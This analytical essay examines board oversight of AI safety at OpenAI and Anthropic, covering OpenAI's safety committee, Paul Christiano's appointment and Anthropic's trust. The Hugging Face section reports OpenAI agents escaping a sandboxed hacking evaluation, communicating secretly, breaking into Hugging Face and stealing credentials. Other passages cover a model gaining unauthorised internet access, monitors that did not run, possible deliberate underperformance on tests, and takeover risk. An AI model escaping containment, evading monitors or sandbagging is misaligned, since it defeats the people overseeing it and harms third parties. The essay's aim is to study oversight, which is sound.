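Clause 10 offers limited protection because it gives the chair only the information that the company's directors receive, so management can keep information from the chair by keeping it from them. The clause would not have helped Toner, who complained that Altman withheld information from the whole board. Clause 13 is a better remedy because it requires the company to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could presumably use this clause to get raw test results or have someone rerun a test.

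Clause 9 defines the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders don't know what that practice was. Neither the contract that creates the right nor the September 2024 board resolution that first set out the committee's authority has been published. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making material changes to that authority, but it doesn't need his consent.

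In September 2026, before Christiano joined, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the company's board. When the nonprofit oversees the company, most of its directors are overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, and one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

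### Who decides on a release

The committee is the last of three groups to look at a model. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff group, first recommends safeguards, and management can then accept or reject its advice. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a designee decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the committee can intervene.

According to another account, in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra, which OpenAI released in early September 2026. Both accounts can be true if the chief executive decides on releases and the committee can veto them. It is less clear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects. Busy part-time directors will block fewer models if releases go ahead by default.

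Reviewing a model last puts the committee at a disadvantage, even if it has an expert director. By the time a model reaches the committee, the staff have finished their assessment, the chief executive has made up his mind, and the launch probably has a date. An expert director can still reopen the technical question, but only from a summary that other people wrote. The committee could get a missing test run more easily if it had asked for it months earlier.

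OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives the committee a role earlier in the process. OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, employee use, and public release, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and that the committee oversees them.

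The earlier stages matter because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, and a committee that looked only at releases would miss that. The models employees use can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. In research, OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on a model to behave well and has to contain it instead.

But the committee's oversight of a stage could range from reading every safety review before the model moves on to hearing a quarterly summary of reviews that ended weeks ago. In September OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. If the committee received these documents, Kolter could examine them while a model was still in training, when it is easier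 to ask for changes.

Any OpenAI employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident publicly, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Because that group also advises management on risk, an independent committee chair would be better suited to settle these disputes.

### Two formal requests for delay

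The best evidence that the committee has an effect is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman on May 12, 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also ended up delaying the model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, also reports him saying that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field, who covered the hearing for The Verge, also reported the two formal requests.

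This is a real difference from 2022, when the outside directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. The committee evidently sees models before they are released, and management waits for its review. Its requests for more data are more interesting, because they suggest that someone on the committee reads the evidence and notices what is missing. Kolter probably helps with this.

The size of the benefit is difficult to judge. Kolter did not publicly identify the models or explain what worried the committee, and a delay could have lasted two days or two months. The committee had been independent for about 20 months when he testified, and OpenAI released many models in that time, so formal requests were rare. Informal questions may have solved most problems first, which would be a good sign. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may never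 have asked for anything that would have hurt OpenAI. Kolter was also testifying as a director of the defendant, so he was unlikely to describe his own committee as ineffective.

He also told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety. He described teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations. When lawyers raised the closing of the superalignment and AGI readiness teams, he said other teams were doing some of their research. The committee depends heavily on these employees because they produce the evidence it reviews.

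Two months later this group was in some turmoil. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced his departure that month. A committee chair who knows the field can at least tell whether the company has lost people it needs in a reorganisation, which is hard to judge from an organisation chart.

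### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 AI agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents got past controls meant to contain them, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. For the board, the important question is what happened at OpenAI in the preceding weeks. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline, mostly from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports:

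- **May 12:** Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but didn't understand its significance.
- **June 27:** Staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- **July 4:** The agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched.
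- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed that someone had attacked it. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible, and by one report it took a week after the attack to do so.
- **July 21:** OpenAI disclosed its models' role.

No public record shows what the committee knew at any of these points. It can't have known about the break-in before the company did. But employees knew about the earlier warnings for weeks, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee that models were getting out of their test environments.

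If nobody told the committee about the warnings, Kolter's expertise was useless for lack of information, as an expert's would have been in 2022. If someone did, the committee either misjudged the warnings or let management continue despite them. A lack of information seems the most likely explanation, though this is a guess. Even OpenAI's own responders thought the matter too minor to stop a test, and people rarely take minor matters to a board committee.

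An expert on the committee might well have helped if the news had reached it in May. A generalist who heard that some agents were leaving each other messages could easily have accepted that this was a nuisance. A researcher would probably have asked how agents in separate environments could communicate at all, and what else they could reach by the same route. Expertise improves the odds of recognizing such a problem, but the team that noticed the messages was presumably technical too, and even the people at OpenAI with the most expertise did not see why the messages mattered.

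The committee can be criticised even if nobody told it anything, because its job under clause 9 is to oversee processes as well as individual decisions. OpenAI has admitted that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In March the company had stressed the importance of monitoring agents it used internally. Even a director with no research background could have asked at any time which tests ran without monitoring, and why.

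The incident also exposed a limit in how the committee seems to use its power. Both formal requests in Kolter's testimony were about delaying models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so it might never have come up for a final review. Formally, the committee's right of approval also covers the company's safety and security actions during development, which could include the decision to resume testing on July 7. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which decisions that right covers.

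Only ten days passed between the advice not to stop the evaluation and the resumption of testing. Part-time directors can intervene that quickly only if a rule requires managers to call them about certain events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. Choosing those events in advance would be a good use of an expert director's time, so that reporting depends less on whether an engineer thinks an anomaly is worth raising.

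OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. As of September 10, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position, according to 凤凰网. Directors usually leave public statements to the company, so his silence is weak evidence of what he did in private.

OpenAI's later conduct was more cautious. In September, its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, EconoTimes reported. The committee or management could have made either decision.

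### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

Not For Private Gain opposed OpenAI's restructuring, which it calls a major loss for the public. Its September 2026 report on each of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general still gave the company credit where it found supporting evidence.

| Clause | Commitment | Not For Private Gain's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant, because of the year's incidents |
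| 9 | The committee has an approval right | Presumed compliant, though the contract is unpublished |
| 10 | The chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and observes the company's | Presumed compliant |
| 11 | The committee can halt a release | Compliant, on the strength of Kolter's testimony |
| 13 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
| 14 | A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Undecided, with the deadline in late October |

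The assessment of clause 8 is the most debatable. An incident like the one at Hugging Face shows that safety measures failed, which can happen even when people care only about the mission. To show a breach, someone would need evidence of what the directors considered, such as minutes of a meeting where they discussed launch dates.

The complaint about staff is more convincing. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although the nonprofit has hired people to give away money. Asked at the trial about safety research staff, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit doesn't do research, but it is odd that the chair of both boards left out its oversight role, which is why the committee is part of the nonprofit.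 Without its own staff, the committee has to rely on part-time directors and on whatever the company's employees choose to prepare for it.

The lawyers also argue that the committee is relying on an outdated policy. OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, although the framework commits the company to reviewing it at least once a year. The text predates the restructuring and the agreement on the committee's power to halt releases. More seriously, it did not set out safeguards for models at the Critical level, which Astra has since reached for cybersecurity. OpenAI had left those safeguards out because it planned to add them before any model reached that level.

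If the committee did have the final say on Astra, it had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough without a settled standard. Generalists can check compliance with a standard, but without one, someone has to judge how the model and its safeguards will perform. Kolter was still the only expert director when OpenAI released Astra. The release may be the clearest case so far of an OpenAI decision that a board without experts would have had to take on trust.

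OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a point-by-point reply, but it has addressed parts of the criticism elsewhere. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, and the lawyers regard it as a watered-down substitute for the older *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the new document in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained its foundation and included internal practices beyond what the law requires. In August it promised to update the older policy in light of the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities. The stage-by-stage reviews announced in November address the worry that oversight begins only at release. OpenAI does not say in any of these statements what the committee knew before July.

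California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office negotiated the agreement, announced in November that the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, EconoTimes reported. Most of what the public knows about the committee's work came from Musk v. Altman, and the new case could reveal much more.

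On September 9, before the deadline, OpenAI filled the second nonprofit-only seat by appointing Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board and to the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano described the committee as having "an important and challenging role".

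## Paul Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation board

Christiano's appointment gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a second expert director. The board of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models, still has no expert with a vote. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano is a director of the Foundation and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, but, like Kolter, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Some press reports got this wrong. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, for example, put him on both boards.

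Christiano's vote counts most on the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. If the other members are still the four who served in September 2024, he has one of five votes, and two of the five members are experts in AI or AI safety. He also has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, which appoints and removes the company's directors. He attends the company's board meetings as an observer, so he can listen and presumably ask questions, but not vote. It is unclear whether he receives the papers for those meetings, because OpenAI's agreement with California guarantees them to the committee's chair but not to its other members, and OpenAI hasn't published the terms of his observer seat.

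### What he adds to Kolter's expertise

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and in April 2024 he joined the US government's AI Safety Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2024), which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His work there has included testing frontier models for abilities that matter to national security.

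Kolter's best-known work is on how people attack models or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, while Christiano has spent his career on the possibility that a model is itself the source of danger. If management reported that a model had failed all 50 trials of a hacking test, Kolter's research would lead him to ask whether the testers had tried hard enough, and Christiano's would lead him to ask whether the model had deliberately underperformed. Any good safety researcher would think of both questions, so their knowledge overlaps a lot, but each has had practice in judging the answers to a different one.

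This matters because OpenAI's worst known incident began with its own agents. In his September statement, Christiano pointed out that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. Such training could lead an agent to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what it has done, and he took the recent incidents as public evidence that this risk is not just theoretical. A director who has thought about such behaviour for years is more likely to recognise its early signs, which OpenAI's staff missed in May. He might also raise false alarms, because someone looking for signs of a takeover will sometimes see them in an ordinary bug. Kolter is in a good position to tell him when that happens.

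Christiano's government work gives him a basis for judging OpenAI's tests. CAISI evaluates other organisations' models, and 凤凰网 reports that his work there covered models from several companies, including OpenAI. Confidentiality rules probably prevent him from telling the committee what he saw at rival companies, but the experience can still help him recognise inadequate testing.

A second expert also makes it easier to check the first. The two can now disagree in front of their colleagues, who will probably learn more from the argument than from a single expert's verdict. Neither can do board work full time, though. Christiano still runs the Alignment Research Center, and he also had his government job when he joined the board.

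### His ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and the government

Christiano left OpenAI five years before he joined its board. He probably still knows people there, who could tell him things that board papers leave out, but he may also find it harder to think badly of them. The Foundation did not say whether he kept any OpenAI equity, but holding equity would be a more serious conflict of interest than having friends at the company.

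Christiano also has links to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) mentions an influential 2016 paper on AI safety that he wrote with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Christiano also once served as an Anthropic trustee. These links make him less likely to simply side with OpenAI.

The government post is the most awkward of his ties. The Foundation's announcement describes him as a current senior technical adviser at CAISI, which tests the models of the company he now oversees. A footnote promises that in this role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. (凤凰网 wrongly called him the head of CAISI. Axios wrote of the post in the past tense, and so did the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November, so he may have left it by then.)

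The recusal is broad and addresses the most obvious problem, that an OpenAI director might help to evaluate the models of OpenAI or its competitors. It also disadvantages the public, because few people in government have his experience of testing frontier models and he cannot use it there while he holds both positions. It is less clear how the recusal applies to general work on standards, which could affect OpenAI without being about OpenAI. The recusal covers only his government work. The Foundation announced no matching rule for the committee, such as whether he would take part when it discusses CAISI's findings on an OpenAI model. According to 凤凰网, the US government had not formally responded to concerns about the conflict as of September 10.

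### Whether he fills the second nonprofit-only seat

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have at least two directors on the nonprofit's board who don't sit on the company's board. Kolter was already one. Under the Delaware Department of Justice's wording, any director without a seat on the company's board qualifies, so Christiano's appointment met the condition about seven weeks early. His role as a non-voting observer at the company's board meetings doesn't disqualify him, because an observer isn't a director.

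The agreement with the California Attorney General is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano qualifies if "current" means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't qualify, and one of the directors who sat on both boards should have given up the company seat.

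The looser reading is probably what everyone had in mind. Before the appointment, Inside Philanthropy reported OpenAI's statement that a second director would join Kolter in the role, which suggests a newcomer. Even Not For Private Gain (2026), which had every reason to read the requirement strictly, described it without the word "current" and urged OpenAI to name someone with expertise in safety and security oversight. OpenAI did so within days.

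The strict reading would have increased independence more, because it would have reduced the number of directors who sit on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both.

### What he has said since joining

On the day of his appointment, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies that it rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. He described his two estimates as subjective beliefs about roughly how big the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce precise ones.

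Christiano's argument depends on how fast AI could improve. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months; Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once that happens, AI systems could build better AI systems, and six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Developers would then have to align far more capable systems in far less time. Semafor describes him as someone who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and to be made safe, so his alarm is a change of position. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the change is mainly about timing, and writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano might have outlined much the same dangers a decade ago.

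By November Christiano sounded more worried. He told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down.

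Headlines gave his new estimate as about 10%, more than double the September figure of 4%. This may overstate the change, because 4% was already "more like" 10% than 1% in terms of ratios. He did seem more pessimistic, however, and cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano also wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. This would be expensive for OpenAI. Intruders he called "extremely unsophisticated" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a developer later slowed down for safety reasons, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead, so each improvement now makes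 a later slowdown harder. He thought fixing security would take months, perhaps as long as a year.

Christiano acknowledged that few people share this view. He thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but didn't say what anyone there thought of the idea. He was giving his own opinion, not the board's, and didn't say whether he has put the proposal to the committee.

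### Does his presence change decisions?

The Foundation said its governance is stronger with people who are "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Sceptics suspect that OpenAI mostly wanted Christiano's reputation. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal, and 凤凰网 asked whether it would really strengthen safety or was another public relations gesture. The timing gives the sceptics some support. Christiano joined after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, as Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) pointed out. He also joined just after the release of Astra, too late to vote on it.

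But OpenAI had to fill the seat by late October regardless of the news, so the timing is weak evidence of its motives. The choice of person is better evidence. OpenAI could have met both states' conditions with a respected academic who rarely speaks to journalists. If it wanted reassurance, Christiano was an odd choice, because he criticised the company on his first day and there are now headlines in which an OpenAI board member warns of an AI takeover.

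A sceptic could argue that a critic on the board is more useful to a company's reputation than a loyalist, because outsiders assume he would object if something were badly wrong. His warnings are also little burden to OpenAI if they don't change its decisions. Christiano seems to have anticipated this argument. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI should get no credit for appointing him. Many people will give it credit anyway, but he could undo much of that by resigning, which gives him some leverage that a less well-known expert wouldn't have. He probably couldn't reveal confidential details if he left, so the public might learn that he was unhappy but not why.

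OpenAI's behaviour since September is consistent with Christiano having made a difference, but doesn't establish that he did. The September pause in training, the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra and the stage-by-stage safety reviews all came after he joined, and a more demanding committee might have pushed for them. However, OpenAI had announced steps to slow its training in August, before he joined, and the September pause followed a new incident that would have alarmed any board. Nobody has publicly credited Christiano with any of these decisions.

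OpenAI has not so far announced that it will stop improving its algorithms, the step Christiano has pressed for hardest. It isn't clear that the committee could order this. Even if it could, Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries. A director who expects rivals to carry on has less reason to vote for a costly pause at one company, however dangerous he thinks the technology is.

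He also told Patel that the industry's risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for developers to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. This is a striking admission from a member of OpenAI's safety committee, although he was speaking about developers in general. It suggests that he doesn't consider his own expertise a sufficient safeguard.

Outsiders could judge his influence much better if they knew how often and why the committee had delayed or restricted models before and after September 2026. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include such details in the annual public reports required by its agreement with California.

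## Anthropic's directors and trustees

Christiano was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up in 2023. Since then, the Trust has lost its only AI researcher, and OpenAI's nonprofit board has gained two expert directors.

### How the Trust elects the board

The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock that has no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that this right at first covered one of five directors and was due to grow to three. The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026, though one of the four needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote,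 in which the founders hold 50.1%. Anthropic completed its public share offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), and the Trust kept its right to fill four seats.

The Trust has the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board, but a vacancy left its appointees without a majority for more than four months in 2026. When Vas Narasimhan joined that spring, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. Jay Kreps, another of the four appointees, resigned in May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found his seat still vacant on October 7. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force allowed the chief executive to break a tie.

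### Who sits on the two bodies

The table lists the directors and trustees after the share offering. The list of directors is based on the October 7 account, so the Trust may have filled Kreps's seat since then.

| Name | Position | Field | Chosen by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Directors** | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | AI research | Shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic; chairs the board | Management | Shareholders |
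| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Venture capital | Shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Consumer technology | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | Corporate finance and government | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Medicine and pharmaceuticals | The Trust |
| Vacant on October 7 | | | The Trust |
| **Trustees** | | | |
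| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; chairs the Trust | Global health | Anthropic's board, in 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | National security policy | Other trustees |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Economics | Other trustees |
| Christopher Stubbs | Professor at Harvard | Physics and astronomy | Other trustees |
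| Vacant in November | | | Other trustees |

Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to supervise, is the only one of the six directors with a research background in machine learning or AI safety. None of the four trustees has one. Security knowledge is also limited. Fontaine knows how governments think about threats rather than how intruders get into networks, and neither the directors nor the trustees include anyone comparable to Nakasone at OpenAI.

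Anthropic employs many experts. In the organisation chart *Anthropic*, Palazzolo puts the company's staff at about 3,000 in May 2026 and notes that all seven co-founders came from OpenAI. Several of the founders, such as Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, are among the best-known researchers in the field. A director could get an excellent second opinion on a test result from staff, but they work for the chief executive.

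Anthropic's chief executive is also the board's technical expert, so if he misjudges a model, no other director is likely to spot the technical mistake. By contrast, OpenAI's expert director in 2023, Sutskever, was not the chief executive and could vote against him.

Narasimhan is probably the best prepared of the outside directors to discuss test results. Drug companies normally have to define success before a trial starts, and anyone who has run one has seen promising drugs fail. He would easily see why 50 trials without a success prove so little. But a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and he can't tell from pharmaceutical experience whether the testers brought out everything a model could do.

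### The Trust since 2023

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had looked for "a deep understanding of the risks, benefits, and trajectory of AI", among other qualities. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among them. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation with a long history in defence. The other three came from charities: Shah, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US.

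Christiano and Matheny both left within a year, and no AI researcher has replaced either of them.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards | AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | First trustees take office | 5 | 1 |
| Within a year | Matheny and Christiano leave | 3 | 0 |
| 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 | 0 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 0 |
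| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 | 0 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 0 |
| October 2026 | Stubbs joins | 4 | 0 |

Christiano, the only alignment researcher the Trust has had, was a trustee in 2023, when the Trust could elect one director. He left well over a year before it could elect four.

The board lost a link to the safety field in the same period. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Luke Muehlhauser stepped down at about the time Kreps joined, to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, Toner's former employer. Muehlhauser was not a machine-learning researcher, so by a strict definition the number of expert directors didn't change, but he had spent years among people who worry about the dangers of AI. Kreps, the first director the Trust appointed, instead had experience building a business, the data-software company Confluent.

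The later trustees are more eminent than the first five, but their backgrounds are further from technical AI and safety. Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, served for about seven months and then became Anthropic's first global affairs officer. There may have been nothing wrong with the move, but it is awkward for a trust meant to be independent of management, because trustees are easier to trust if nobody expects them to take jobs at the company.

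Bernanke steered the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it stressed that he would help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. He has probably made more high-stakes decisions on bad information than anyone else on either body. That experience is useful to a board that faces the same problem, but it doesn't help him read a model evaluation.

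Stubbs is harder to classify. He is best known for helping discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, but *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists other relevant work. Stubbs was the first project scientist for what became the Rubin Observatory in Chile. He belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. He has also written about how to keep AI-assisted research reproducible when a model can give different answers to the same question.

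Someone with Stubbs's record would see at once why repeated trials of one task might not count as independent evidence. Observational astronomers spend much of their time asking whether they failed to see something because it wasn't there or because the instrument was too weak, which is close to the question of elicitation. JASON's members assess technical claims made by others, who often want a particular answer. I expect Stubbs to be much better than the average director at finding flaws in a risk report.

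He still isn't an expert in the sense used here. He uses AI tools in his research every day, but he has not spent his career training models or studying how they deceive their testers, and an outsider may not know what skilled testers could have tried. He also has a mild connection to the company. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's largest faculty, where he helped arrange access to several leading models, including Claude. That made him something like a customer, which is a much weaker tie than equity or a job.

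### The wording of the prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives investors a slightly different description of the trustees. Its cover describes the Trust as "intended to operate" as an independent body of trustees "with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise".

Of those four fields, Fontaine covers national security, Bernanke and Fontaine cover public policy, and Shah covers social enterprise. No trustee is an obvious match for the fourth, AI safety. Anthropic listed the same four fields, in the same order, when it introduced the Trust in 2023. The description was accurate then because Christiano was a trustee, and Anthropic seems to have kept the wording after the membership changed.

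More charitably, "intended" may describe an aim that the trustees will meet when they fill the vacant seat, or Anthropic may count what trustees learn on the job. Shah has been a trustee for more than three years and presumably knows a good deal about how the company handles risk. But an investor would most naturally take the phrase to mean that at least one trustee came to the job with a background in AI safety, and neither reading supports that.

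When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it wrote that it chooses trustees for expertise "across a wide range of areas", and did not list AI safety among the requirements in that passage. According to loops, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public as of early October. The trust agreement could settle whether any seat is reserved for a safety expert, and the voting agreement might limit which directors the Trust can appoint.

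### What the board and the Trust can see and approve

The missing expertise matters because directors and trustees have technical decisions to make. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, management usually decides first, but both bodies must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the risks posed by other companies' models.

In such a report, the company would argue roughly that a rival's model can already help people do this dangerous thing, so its own model adds little danger. A company with a product to sell has a strong incentive to believe this, so it makes sense to require approval from people with no stake in the sale.

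Trustees can do part of this job without technical help. Bernanke, for example, would surely notice that if every developer argues this way, each can excuse the next and the total risk keeps rising. But trustees need expertise to check the argument's factual premises, including whether the rival's model really has the same ability or only scores the same on one test, whether the rival's safeguards are harder to get around, and whether an attacker could do more with both models than with either alone. Trustees who can't check these have to take management's word on the reports where the policy gives them a say.

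The Trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. Examples that loops found in the charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. Loops presumes that the purpose is to let the Trust act through its directors if it objects. The notice informs the trustees but gives them no vote on the action itself, and a model transfer triggers it only if somebody at Anthropic first decides that the model is capable enough.

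Trustees also advise management, particularly on decisions about AI's risks and its effects on society, according to Kahn. This advice can be influential because it comes early and informally, but outsiders can't measure its influence, and management is free to ignore the advice.

The most useful power for trustees who lack expertise may be a right to request an external review of a risk report. *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about Anthropic's plans to go public, lists this right among the Trust's powers. It would let trustees who can't judge the quality of the elicitation get an assessment from someone who can. Such reviews are practical, since METR, an independent evaluator, has already reviewed part of one of Anthropic's risk reports.

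Even with a right to ask for help, the trustees face three decisions that are hard for generalists. They have to notice when a report needs a second look, though a weak report by a skilled team may read as well as a strong one. They have to choose a reviewer without relying too much on management's suggestions. And if the reviewer and management disagree, they have to decide whom to believe. A standing rule that someone outside the company reviews every important report would remove the first problem, and trustees could get a review without seeming to accuse management of something.

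The trustees comment publicly at least once a year. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with about two pages of commentary from the Trust. In her foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Readers need an independent opinion on this goal more than on the other four, but it is the one the trustees are least equipped to judge.

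### The rollout of Mythos

There is little public information about what the trustees have changed at Anthropic. The best sign of their influence is that they reportedly encouraged the company to limit the rollout of Mythos, one of its most capable models.

If the account is right, it counts in favour of generalists. Trustees who can't run an evaluation can still understand that a powerful model could do harm in the wrong hands, and that releasing it to a few organisations first leaves room to correct mistakes, but they need a truthful briefing and the confidence to speak up. The account also suggests that the Trust hears about some releases in time to comment, whereas OpenAI's outside directors did not hear about ChatGPT in time to do so.

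But encouraging a decision is much weaker than forcing one. Management may already have been planning a limited release, in which case the trustees were agreeing with it. Management also seems to have regarded the model as dangerous, and generalists can respond sensibly to a warning like that. An expert would be most valuable when management believes a model is safe but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Mythos episode can't show how the trustees would do in that situation.

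### Does the Trust need a safety researcher?

After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People like Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke know how to run institutions, avoid scandals and replace a failing executive. But he objects that Anthropic presents the Trust as protection against dangers that few institutions have ever faced, and that the trustees have no special knowledge of those dangers.

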